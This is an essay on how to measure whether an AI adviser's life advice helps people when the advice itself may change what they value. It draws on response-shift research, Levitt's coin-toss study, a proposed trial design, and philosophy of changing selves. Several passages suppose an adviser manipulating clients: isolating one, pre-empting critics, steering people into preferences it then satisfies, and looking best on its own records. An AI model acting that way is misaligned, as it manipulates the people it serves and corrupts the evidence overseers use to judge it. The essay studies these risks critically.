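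Suppose that people like Mira stay in their present job unless someone advises them to leave, and that this job scores 6 for standing, 6 for quiet and 4 for company. A researcher randomly assigns a thousand of them to two equal groups. The first group gets no advice and stays. The second gets an adviser that recommends the promotion, and everyone takes it. A year later, people in the first group rate their lives 6 and people in the second rate theirs 8, so the advice raised ratings by two points.

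The table shows each job's score under the weights people start with (half standing, half quiet) and the weights they have after a year in the promotion (half standing, half company).

| | Weights before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|
| Present job | 6 | 5 |
| Promotion | 6 | 8 |

The researcher sees only the 6 at the top left and the 8 at the bottom right. By the earlier weights the promotion was no improvement at all, and by the later weights it was worth three points. The trial's answer of two points is not the value of the promotion by either standard. If R(life, weights) is the rating of a life by a set of weights, the trial measures

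*R(promotion, after) − R(present job, before)*

*= [R(promotion, before) − R(present job, before)] + [R(promotion, after) − R(promotion, before)]*

*= 0 + 2*

The first bracket is the change in her life, and the second is the change in her preferences. We could equally well count the change in her preferences first. She would then rate her present job one point lower and gain three points by moving, for the same total of two.

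Suppose a different adviser gets Mira a quiet office along with the promotion, raising the promotion's score for quiet from 3 to 7. She would rate her new life 8 without any change in her weights. The researcher could not use these ratings to distinguish the two advisers, however many people took part. Statisticians say a quantity is not identified when different values of it would produce the same data. The British trial of GPT-4o had the same limitation, although two or three weeks may have been too short for it to matter much.

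Researchers usually assume the problem does not arise. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) lists comparability over time among the standard assumptions behind life satisfaction statistics. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the worry to the education research of G. S. Howard and his colleagues in the 1970s. They pointed out that anyone who compares self-ratings assumes that people's internal standards are the same in both groups and stay the same between tests.

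### Three reasons for a new rating

Howard's team ran into the problem with a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, although they said in interviews that it had helped. The team suspected that participants were now judging themselves by a different standard, and called this a response shift. Health researchers took up the idea because people with life-threatening illnesses often report that their quality of life is stable or even improving.

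Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe three changes that can lie behind such a rating:

- **Recalibration.** Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10. Then they have renal colic, which is far worse than any pain they had imagined, and they now rate the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritisation.** A car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability. Friendships come to matter more to their quality of life, and physical ability matters less.
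- **Reconceptualisation.** After a period of depression, someone counts exhaustion as part of their mental health, though they used to think of it as physical.

Any of these could raise Mira's rating from 6 to 8. After a dreadful spring, she might give an 8 to the kind of life she once rated 6, even if neither her life nor her wants had changed. She might give more weight to company, which is a preference shift. Or she might now define "company" to include colleagues as well as friends. The last two are hard to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, which combines the results of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, reports that changes in priorities and definitions often occur together.

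Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, object that the term combines measurement errors with real changes in quality of life. They argue that recalibration is an error, but that someone who adapts to an illness may really be living better. The US National Research Council makes a similar distinction, according to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*. Vanier and colleagues would keep the term, but only for cases where a change in what the questionnaire was meant to measure doesn't fully explain the change in a rating.

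Mira's 8 is correct if the questionnaire was meant to measure how well her life meets her current priorities, but the rise from 6 to 8 is an error if it was meant to measure how well her life meets a fixed set of priorities.

The events that people seek advice about may themselves cause recalibration. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, analysed British surveys that followed the same people over time. Unemployment and widowhood appeared to have particularly strong effects on how people used the wellbeing scale.

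### Rating the past again

Howard's team proposed a remedy called the then-test. After the course, people rate themselves as they are now, then as they were before it. If they use the same scale for both ratings, recalibration doesn't affect the difference between them.

The correction can be large. Suarez-Almazor and Cox studied 358 people who had a hip or knee replaced. Before surgery, the patients rated their health 56.1 on average, but looking back afterward, they rated their earlier health 45.3. Someone with those two ratings who now reports 75 has gained about 19 points measured from the original rating and about 30 measured from the then-test.

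Patients whose health was better after surgery tended to rate their past health lower. They may have realised only afterwards how ill they had been, but they may also have misremembered. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people remembered their lives as having improved more than they had, and unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. A contented client would therefore tend to remember the past as worse than it was, and a then-test would overstate how much the advice had helped.

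The then-test could mislead even if Mira remembered her old job perfectly, because she now judges it by her new weights and rates it 5. The test puts the benefit of the promotion at 8 − 5 = 3 points, which is its value by her later standard alone. That correction is right if she has only recalibrated, but if her priorities have changed, it leaves out the standard she held when she asked for the advice.

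### Rating other people's lives

Another method, anchoring vignettes, does not rely on memory. Participants rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people before and after, so any change in the ratings must come from the rater.

Asking Mira to rate two vignettes at the start and again a year later would distinguish a change in her priorities from a change in how she uses the scale. Anna's life scores 7 for standing, quiet and company, so its weighted average is 7 whatever weights Mira uses. If Mira's rating of it rises from 7 to 9, she is using the scale differently. Beth's life scores 9 for standing, 3 for quiet and 7 for company, the same scores as the promotion. If Mira still rates Anna's life 7 but raises Beth's from 6 to 8, her priorities have changed.

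The method assumes that people judge Anna by the standards they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands her description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested these assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, partly with objective measures of how well they could move and think. Neither assumption held across countries, although people within some of the countries seemed to understand the descriptions in the same way.

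Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, interviewed 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis. They chose patients whose doctors expected their health to change, because that is when a response shift, a change in how people judge, is likely. The patients rated 16 imaginary people, and 93 of them repeated the ratings three to six months later. The two sets of ratings agreed poorly, but mostly didn't move in a consistent direction. The researchers also asked patients to think aloud, and still couldn't tell whether anyone had changed how they judged.

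Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, compare eleven methods and conclude that none is best. They treat the then-test as a way to detect and correct recalibration, and changed vignette ratings as a sign of new priorities, but they list no way to correct for new priorities. Suppose Mira answered perfectly and a researcher could work out her weights in both years. The researcher could then fill in all four scores for the two jobs, but would still not know whether the promotion had improved her life by three points or not at all.

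### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes the nearest thing to a randomised trial of life advice. In January 2013, Levitt opened a website that tossed a virtual coin for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, and said how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative for Levitt to survey. The site then tossed the coin, and heads usually meant making the change. In about a year it recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about leaving a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship.

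Surprisingly many people followed the coin. Two months later, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than those who got tails. For decisions that outside raters considered important, the difference was 11 points at two months and about the same at six.

People who made a change were happier than people who didn't, but they may have differed in other ways, as the followers and non-followers in the British trial probably did. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they then did. For important decisions at six months, his estimates imply that heads raised happiness by about 0.241 points on a ten-point scale and raised the share who made a change by 0.112. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the effect of the change itself was

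*0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points*

This is an average for people whose decision the coin settled, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.4.

Levitt also asked people at two months whether they thought they had made the correct decision. He scored a yes as 1, a no as 0 and anything else as 0.5. The table gives his estimates of the effect of making a change.

| | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
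|---|---|---|
| Belief that the decision was correct, two months | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Happiness, two months | +0.55 | −0.07 |
| Happiness, six months | +2.15 | −0.08 |

Both effects on approval are clear, but the only clear effect on happiness is the 2.15. For important decisions, people approved of the change before they were measurably happier. Across the less important decisions, they approved of the change but were on average no happier at either survey. (People who went on a diet were happier at two months, but not clearly so at six.) If a developer had judged its adviser by people's approval after two months, the adviser would have seemed successful with both kinds of decision.

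Friends and relatives broadly confirmed what people said about themselves. For 323 important decisions, Levitt had six-month reports from both the person deciding and a friend or relative. People who had made a change were happier than those who had not, by 1.34 points in their own ratings and 1.41 in their friends' ratings. They were probably not just exaggerating to please Levitt, though they may have hidden unhappiness from their friends too. This comparison is not based on the coin toss, so it cannot show that the changes made people happier, and Levitt had too few reports from friends to test that.

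The participants were unusual. Most had heard of the site through Freakonomics, Levitt's books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt received only 8,159 surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before he could send everyone a second one. People who followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, and he calculates that this difference could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

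The division also magnifies small errors. On important decisions, about 89 people in 100 did what they would have done anyway. If getting heads had made everyone 0.1 points happier, perhaps because it felt like encouragement, the calculation would have added 0.9 points to the estimated effect of making a change. The estimates for single questions are especially rough. Leaving a job appears to raise happiness by 5.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7.

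The coin toss did not depend on anyone's circumstances, so the experiment shows what happens when undecided people make a change, not what good advisers achieve. Levitt did not ask what people valued, so we do not know how much of the 2.15 points came from people judging their lives by a new standard. His design would still work for testing an AI adviser, and researchers could add other kinds of evidence.

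### What the client wanted beforehand

Before she talks to the adviser, Mira could write down how much weight she gives to standing, quiet and company, with examples of what she means by each. A year later someone else could judge her life by that list. The promotion would still score 6, and the adviser would get no credit for her fondness for her colleagues.

This evidence suits desire theorists who give priority to the wants people have when they ask for advice. Those who count only informed wants could object that Mira wrote the list before she knew what either life was like. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* notes that people who imagine having an illness or disability generally expect a lower quality of life than patients report, partly because they do not foresee how they would adapt. Mira's list may be wrong because she, too, did not foresee how she would adapt.

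An adviser could influence the list by helping her write it. It could also persuade her afterwards that by "quiet" she had always meant freedom from worry about money. The examples she wrote make the later persuasion harder, because she can check the adviser's claim against them.

### What people in the other life think

Researchers could also ask people in each life to rate the other one. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports a survey of this kind. It covered 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that makes an opening in the abdomen for waste to leave the body. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of them. These former patients put a much lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did, although they had lived that way themselves. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* presents this as part of a wider pattern, in which many patients come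 to rate life with a disease or disability more highly after several years.

We can't tell from this which group is right. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may have stopped minding a real loss. Mira's case is equally unresolved, since people in each life prefer their own. The ratings would be more informative if one group preferred the other's life. If people settled in the city rated the town 8 and their own life 6, and people in the town also rated the town higher, the town would be better by both groups' standards.

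These ratings are most useful to desire theorists who want informed judges, though most raters will have lived only one of the two lives. Hedonists would rather know how the raters feel. Even honest raters judge other lives from the perspective of their own. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues found in *It must be awful for them* that people's own health influenced how they rated health conditions. An adviser could add to this bias by telling its city clients every week that small towns are dull.

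### Outcomes that do not depend on opinion

Researchers could measure things that an adviser can't change by persuasion alone, such as a client's blood pressure and bank balance. They could also record how often she sees friends and whether she could leave her new life if she wanted to, which depends on things like savings, qualifications and having somewhere to stay. Such measures would show that the adviser had isolated Tomas, as long as the researchers counted his friends rather than asking him whether he had enough.

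Objective-list theorists count these outcomes as part of a better life if they are on the list. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes something similar for whole economies. She argues that AI could become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so she defines value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. Hedonists and desire theorists would treat health and income only as evidence of a better life. But a desire theorist has a special reason to care about the ability to leave, because staying in a life is stronger evidence that someone wants it when she could easily give it up.

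An adviser can still choose which lives to recommend. If its developer rewards it for raising clients' incomes, it will steer Mira toward the promotion whatever she cares about. Her income will really rise, but the developer will have decided that income matters more than quiet.

### Friends and time

Friends can notice that Mira has become short-tempered or has stopped singing in her choir. This is useful to a hedonist, who cares about her mood, and to an objective-list theorist, who may care about the choir. It is less useful to a desire theorist, because friends may not know what she wants. Friends also hear about her life mainly from her, so an adviser that convinces her may convince them through her. Researchers should ask her to name the friends before she moves, because friends she makes in the city are likely to share its values. They should ask Tomas early too, because later he would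 have nobody left to name. They should also ask the friends whether the person would make the same choice again, which Levitt regretted leaving out when he asked friends what the person had done and how happy the person was.

A longer study would show whether a benefit lasts. The break-up chatbot's advantage had mostly gone after a month, while the gains in Levitt's study appeared only after two months. Hedonists have the most reason to wait, because they want to add up how someone feels over the years. But waiting also gives Mira's standard more time to change. Unhappy clients may stop replying, and an adviser can keep reassuring the others by talking to them every day.

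Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that people adapt through many processes, some good for them and some bad. They discuss an old question, whether people whose reported happiness returns to its usual level really feel as they did before or just give the same feelings a new label. To make relabelling less likely, researchers could message Mira at random moments and ask how she feels right then, without asking her to judge her life. She might still change how she uses the scale, so they would need Anna as well.

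### Options the adviser would not recommend

If nobody moves to the town, none of this evidence can be used to compare it with the promotion. An adviser that recommends the promotion to everyone can look best on its own records for the same reason a performatively stable model can. Researchers therefore have to recommend the town to some clients at random. They could do this fairly with clients who find it hard to choose, as Mira does, and who agree to take part.

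This comparison is necessary whichever theory of well-being is correct, and it does not favour any of them. The adviser could still influence the result by presenting one option more enthusiastically. If it told people that they would love the city and would probably get used to the town, some would make its forecasts come true. Someone else should therefore write both recommendations, with equal enthusiasm.

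### A trial for Mira's adviser

A trial that combined these kinds of evidence might go as follows:

1. Researchers who do not work for the developer recruit people who are choosing between a promotion and a small town, and who rate the two within a point of each other. They explain that chance may decide what the adviser recommends, and that either life may change what people want.
2. Before anyone talks to the adviser, participants write down their weights, explain what they mean by standing, quiet and company, rate Anna and Beth, and name two friends. The researchers record their sleep, income, savings and how often they see friends.
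3. The researchers divide the participants at random into three groups. One gets the adviser's own recommendation. Another gets the promotion or the town by the toss of a coin, in words that the researchers wrote. The last group fills in a form about the decision and gets no recommendation.
4. For three years, the researchers survey everyone, including people who ignored the recommendation. Participants report their mood at random moments. Once a year they score both lives for standing, quiet and company, state their weights, and rate Anna and Beth again. The researchers repeat their own measurements and survey the friends.
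5. Before they see any results, the researchers publish their test for an improvement. For example, people must be better off than the group without a recommendation both by their original weights and by their later ones, with no loss of sleep, savings or friends.

The number of people the researchers need depends on how many follow the coin. Suppose the promotion is one point better than the town by some standard, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2. If the coin changes as few decisions as it did for Levitt's important questions, the researchers need about 5,200 people per recommendation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it changes 40 decisions in 100, they need about 390. People may well follow a chatbot more readily than a coin, which would reduce the number needed.

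Suppose researchers tested four advisers in this way, each with its own favourite recommendation, and found that people who received no recommendation stayed in their present jobs. The promotion with two days a week at home scores 5 for quiet. People rate the third life 4 before living it and 9 afterwards. My only new assumption about the other lives is that people living the third life would rate their old job 5.

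| Recommendation | Gain over present job, original weights | Gain over present job, later weights |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion with two days at home | +1 | +3 |
| Promotion | 0 | +3 |
| Small town | 0 | +3 |
| Third life | −2 | +4 |

The first adviser passes the test if its clients also keep their sleep, savings and friends. This is good evidence that it improved their lives, because they gained by both their original standard and their later one. A developer who looked only at the later ratings would have preferred the adviser that recommends the third life, even though its clients lost two points by their original standard.

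The trial would not show that the third life was bad for them, because that depends on whether the earlier or the later weights should count, or whether some objective list overrides both. It also would not rank the promotion against the town. Both gain three points by people's later weights, but those weights differ between the city and the town, and each group would still rate the other's life 5. If mood, health and friendships were also equal, the researchers would have no reason to prefer either recommendation.

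The results would also be averages for people who could hardly decide, so they would not show what the adviser does for someone with a strong preference, or whether Mira herself was one of the clients who gained.

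## Whose judgement should count, the person's before the advice or after it?

No trial could show whether the third life is good for the people who take it until someone decides which of their weights count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that a developer could use to score an AI. Each rule relies on the judgements of a different self, meaning the person with the values they hold at a particular time. Three examples show how the rules differ. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until he sees one. Diana wants her AI trainer to urge her off the couch only after it has done so. Derek, whose story comes from Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet, and his assistant could encourage him to write, but he would hate being a poet. The table shows what the AI that scores highest under each rule would do over several steps if it met each person before they changed.

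| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Pushes him | Pushes him | Pushes her |
| Real-time reward | Each self for its own time | Pushes him | Leaves him alone | Pushes her |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
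| Natural shifts reward | The self they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each self for its own time, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer considers correct | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
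| ParetoUD | Every possible self, in agreement | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

(Under final reward, the AI encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. His ambition returns, and he looks back on his time as a poet with approval.)

Many people would want the AI to leave Bob and Derek alone and to get Diana to exercise. Only privileged reward can produce all three results, and only if the developer has already chosen to judge by the preferences of the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories, the Derek who hates writing and the Diana who likes to exercise. The other rules must treat Bob and Diana alike because their numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either can reward influence that people would not want or is so cautious that it may permit only inaction.

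### The earlier self

The argument for judging the advice by Mira's earlier preferences is that she held them when she asked for it. It also seems that an AI could gain nothing by changing her preferences if its advice were always scored by the ones she had at the start.

Derek's case shows that this is wrong. The life his earlier self rates most highly would turn him into someone who hates it, so the AI changes him in order to satisfy his earlier preferences. The rule can also lock people in. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the AI would keep showing them to him and would revive his interest if it faded. A therapy chatbot trained in this way would encourage a client's unhealthy habits of thought even if he was about to question them.

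*The Desire Machine* adds that almost any change in desires would seem bad if judged by the person's earlier desires. Someone who wants coffee every morning will think less of a future in which they no longer want it, because they would then be less likely to get it. By this reasoning, nobody should ever have given up their childhood desires.

The earlier self may also be in no position to judge. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson about a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but until she leaves the room she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in a similar position:

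1. To choose rationally, people need at least a rough idea of how good each outcome would be.
2. When people decide whether to have a child in the usual way, how good an outcome is depends mostly on what it would be like for them.
3. They cannot know what having a child would be like, or which emotions and desires it would give them, until they have one.
4. They therefore cannot choose rationally by imagining what it would be like, whether they decide to have a child or not.

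If moving to a small town is like this, Mira's rating of it today is little more than a guess. The move is probably less like this than parenthood is, because she can try the town first by renting a room there for a fortnight. Her adviser could also tell her that a thousand similar clients rated the town 8 after a year. She would then know how satisfied she was likely to be, but those clients were judging by values they had acquired by living there. Elsewhere Paul suggests that finding out what such a life is like, and who one would become, is another reason to choose it.

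### The later self

A person who has followed the advice at least knows what the new life is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein relied on this later judgement in their test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any options. A nudge passes if people would afterwards judge themselves better off, given all the relevant evidence and time to think.

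*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection that Paul and Sunstein raised to this test. Someone prefers not to have children, but the government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has led them to do something they did not want, knowing that adopting would change what they wanted.

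Pettigrew also retells a harsher example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no risk. A child conceived later would be a different child. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not wait for another, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

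*The Desire Machine* describes a device that alters people's brains so that they want whatever actually happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, and they become lethargic because they see no reason to change anything. If a developer scored an adviser only by its clients' later approval, no advice could score higher than sending everyone to the machine.

### Three compromises

Real-time reward lets each self judge the part of the life it lives through, which seems fair. But a long contented period can then outweigh the short miserable one that produced it, as happened with Tomas. Myopic reward prevents such long plans by counting only the next step, but it still pushes Derek towards poetry because his ambitious self approves of that step.

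People's values change even without an AI's advice, so natural shifts reward judges the advice by the values they would have had anyway. Mira would have tossed a coin, so without advice she would have had an equal chance of becoming a city self or a town self. The city self rates the promotion 8 and the town self rates it 5, for an average of 6.5. The town also averages 6.5, so the rule ranks the two options equally. It works less well for a woman who, without advice, would have resigned herself to a violent marriage, because it judges advice to leave by the values of her resigned self. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the AI to alter how her preferences develop, for better or worse.

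The developer could instead appeal to an idealised self, which is one version of privileged reward. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Such a self would not believe a false rumour about the town's employer. But no real person could become her, so nobody can ask her what she wants, and Carroll and colleagues see no reliable way to work it out from what people say now. An adviser that claims to serve her has to guess. She might also be undecided, since she could know every fact about both lives and still not know how much weight to give standing and quiet.

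### When every self agrees

If we can't decide which self is right, we could ask an adviser to satisfy all of them. Carroll and colleagues call an AI's policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

*EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every θ*

Here θ is one of the person's possible reward functions, and EU is the total rating it would give, on average, to what happens. If several policies pass, ParetoUD picks one for which no other passing policy is better for some selves without being worse for others.

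In a variant of Mira's case, she starts out caring only about standing, so she rates the promotion 9 and the small town 3. Without an adviser, she would take the promotion. An adviser could persuade her to move to the town, or help her get two days a week at home along with the promotion, which raises that job's score for quiet from 3 to 5. Her preferences after a year in either place are the same as before.

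| Who is judging | Promotion (no adviser) | Small town | Promotion with two days at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira when she asks | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Mira after a year in the city | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Mira after a year in the town | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Sending Mira to the town fails the test. The Mira who lives there would be delighted, but the other two would rather have had no adviser. The days at home pass the test because one Mira gains a point and the others lose none, so ParetoUD would rank them above doing nothing.

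The test rules out recommending the third life, but it also rules out much ordinary advice. In the original case, where Mira tosses a coin if nobody advises her, recommending the promotion fails because the Mira who lives in the town rates the promotion 5 and the coin toss 6.5 on average. Recommending the town fails for the same reason, so the test lets the adviser do no more than toss the coin for her.

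Under this test, selves who may never exist can also veto advice. If an adviser were persuasive enough to turn Mira into someone who hated working at home, that Mira's judgement would count, and the two days at home would no longer pass. So the more ways an adviser could change its clients, the less the test allows it to recommend.

Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree can also be too permissive. Pettigrew describes someone who rates a life with a child 128 and a life without one 120. If they adopt, they will rate the life with a child 12 and the life without one 8. Both selves prefer the child, so by this test adopting is unambiguously desirable if the person would otherwise stay childless. But they would go from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. We can object to this only by comparing the 12 with the 120, although these ratings come from different selves.

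### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew thinks we can make such comparisons. *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that a person is like a group of selves with different values, and that the present self should choose on behalf of them all by giving each self a weight and averaging their ratings.

In his examples, the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. The first row of the table describes a reluctant person who would become a happy parent, and the second describes the person who would become an unhappy parent.

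| | Child: rating now | Child: rating later | Child: weighted average | No child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

Only the happy parent should adopt. Pettigrew applies the same averages to nudges, and he considers a nudge legitimate only if the averages favour it both before and after it happens.

With these weights, the original Mira would score the third life at (3 × 4 + 9) / 4 = 5.25 and the promotion at (3 × 6 + 8) / 4 = 6.5, so she should refuse the third life. The third life would score higher only if she gave more than two thirds of the weight to her future self.

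Pettigrew sets some limits on the weights. People should usually give every self some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them or a future self whom the choice will affect especially strongly. They may give less to a self they can hardly recognise, and none to one whose values they find abhorrent. These limits still allow many different weightings, and a high enough rating from one self can dominate the average. The reluctant parent should adopt if the later rating is above 24, so an adviser that could make people enthusiastic enough afterwards would overcome almost any initial reluctance.

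Many people have also never considered how much weight to give their future selves, and an adviser could choose the weights for them. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such people only if it has strong evidence that the weights they would have chosen themselves would have favoured the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. That could well include a company whose chatbot advises millions of people.

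### Changing the world or changing one's desires

In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), Dorsey argues that the satisfaction a choice creates cannot count in favour of that choice. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests she needs to become one, or she can take a pill that will make her permanently prefer being a pilot. She would be equally well off either way, but Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Her contentment as a pilot cannot be a reason to take the pill, because she would have that reason only if she took it.

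This would explain neatly why an adviser cannot justify its advice by pointing to Mira's love of her new life.

Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* that people do just as well to adjust their desires to the world as the world to their desires. Heathwood suspects that we object to Faith's pill because we dislike mind-altering drugs, because her ambition is an old one and because astronauts seem to achieve more than pilots. Another example avoids these distractions. Riesen has to paint his house white or grey, and slightly prefers white. If he thought about it a little longer, he would come to prefer grey, though not because he had learned anything new. He will be glad of whichever colour he chooses. Heathwood argues that on Dorsey's view Riesen ought to stop thinking and choose white, which is hard to believe.

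In Heathwood's last example, Steven has severe depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him love cold weather and the other would make him love warm weather. He should obviously take the drug that makes him love the cold. Yet that drug is the better choice because of a preference he would have only if he took it.

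Steven's case is convincing, so the satisfaction a choice creates can sometimes be a reason to make it. But this does not make Mira's 8 better evidence. Riesen will be glad of either colour, so his gladness cannot show that he chose well. Heathwood agrees that it makes no difference which he chooses. If Mira's two lives are equally good for her, it makes no difference which her adviser recommends either. If more satisfaction always makes a life better, Mira should take the third life and drop her friends, and it is hard to see why she should stay out of the desire machine.

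*The Desire Machine* proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more worth wanting. People who leave the machine want every injustice that occurs, so satisfying their desires does them little good. On this view, people's desires alone don't determine what is good for them, so somebody has to judge what is worth wanting.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* explores a different solution, on which it is good to satisfy people's existing preferences but not to create new ones in order to satisfy them. On some versions, it is still bad to create a preference that will be frustrated. These versions can explain Steven's choice, since the wrong drug would leave him longing for warmth in Fargo. An adviser would also get no credit for the 9 that Mira would come to give the third life, but neither would a music teacher for a pupil who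 comes to love Bach.

### Approval on reflection

Many liberal philosophers would let people judge for themselves whether a change in their preferences was acceptable. According to Pettigrew, they hold that outside influences are compatible with autonomy as long as people endorse their aims after reflecting on those aims and how they acquired them. Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences relied on a similar test, which Mira would have passed in either life.

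Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why a person's values so easily pass her own scrutiny. Someone who has three values and asks whether the first is worth having will use all three to answer, including the one in question. She could instead ask whether a person with only the other two should adopt it, but the answer would be about someone else.

Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that it is also unclear when someone has to endorse a preference to be autonomous. If it is enough to endorse it while one has it, an addict who approves of his addiction is autonomous. But if people must have endorsed it beforehand, many parents are not autonomous, because they would once have rejected the values they now live by.

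Defenders of reflection can make the test harder by asking Mira under varied conditions, such as after a month without the adviser or during a week in the town. If she prefers the city only on days when she has talked to the adviser, her preference should probably count for little. But people's answers may conflict without any sign of manipulation. Diana gives one answer about her trainer when she is tired and another when she is energetic. Both answers are sincere, so somebody still has to decide which one should count.

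They could also tell people how their preferences arose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) treats the cause of a change as important in deciding whether an AI should adapt to it. If people have changed their moral views by thinking a question through, the AI should follow them, but it might ignore answers that vary at random. Knowing the cause would help someone who discovered that hidden pictures had made her like small towns. It would not help in another of Pettigrew's examples, where a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The parent loves the child and so, even after learning about these methods, is happy that the government used them.

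Exposure to critics is perhaps the most useful of these safeguards. Mira could talk to people who had left the city, and to friends who knew her before. Tomas might stop calling himself content after a few evenings with people who enjoy company. But critics have to appeal to the values a person has now, and an adviser could prepare its clients for the critics' arguments by describing them in advance.

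These checks can detect approval that depends on secrecy, isolation or constant reassurance, but they cannot be used to choose between two lives when people would go on endorsing either. Ruan similarly distinguishes satisfying an AI-induced preference from a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. She asks whether people understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their aims. Tomas would find it hard to change his aims because he has no friends left to ring.

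### Learning to want something else

An adviser that teaches well will sometimes change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes how health workers try to change people's desire to smoke, and how feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when unequal power has shaped them. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The women Nussbaum met near Mahabubnagar became angry about their water supply only after a government programme led them to expect better. A rule protecting their earlier standard would have stopped the programme.

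People also try to change themselves. In the interview *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (Leiter Reports, 2018), Callard asks why someone who does not yet appreciate classical music would take a class in it. The best reason is the value of the music, but the student cannot yet see that value. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that part of it makes sense to her now and she will fully understand the rest only once she has become the person she is trying to be.

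Callard calls this process aspiration, and uses it to answer a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Either the student's new love of music follows from values she already had, and she hasn't really changed, or it doesn't, and something changed her but she did not change herself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The student tries to hear what a lover of music would hear, and judges her present efforts by how far they fall short. Teachers and parents can help, but she acquires the new value through her own work rather than just ending up with it.

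*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that the students Callard describes respect what they pursue only intellectually and don't desire it. Real beginners in music often already enjoy a few tunes. If so, they have ordinary reasons to continue, and their earlier and later selves differ less than Callard suggests.

Her account still seems to give the later self the same authority that caused trouble with Bob and the desire machine. The student asked for the change and works towards it, while Mira only asked where to live, but this can't be the whole difference between them. Schoolchildren rarely ask to learn fractions, and the women near Mahabubnagar had not asked anyone to make them dissatisfied. And a recruit to a cult may work very hard to become a believer.

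A more important difference is that the music student may attend every class and still be bored, or decide that her teacher has terrible taste. Her approval is therefore some evidence about the class, and others can check whether she now hears things she used to miss. They could also check the women's new complaints by testing the water. Mira would have approved of whichever life she chose, so her approval is not evidence that the advice was good.

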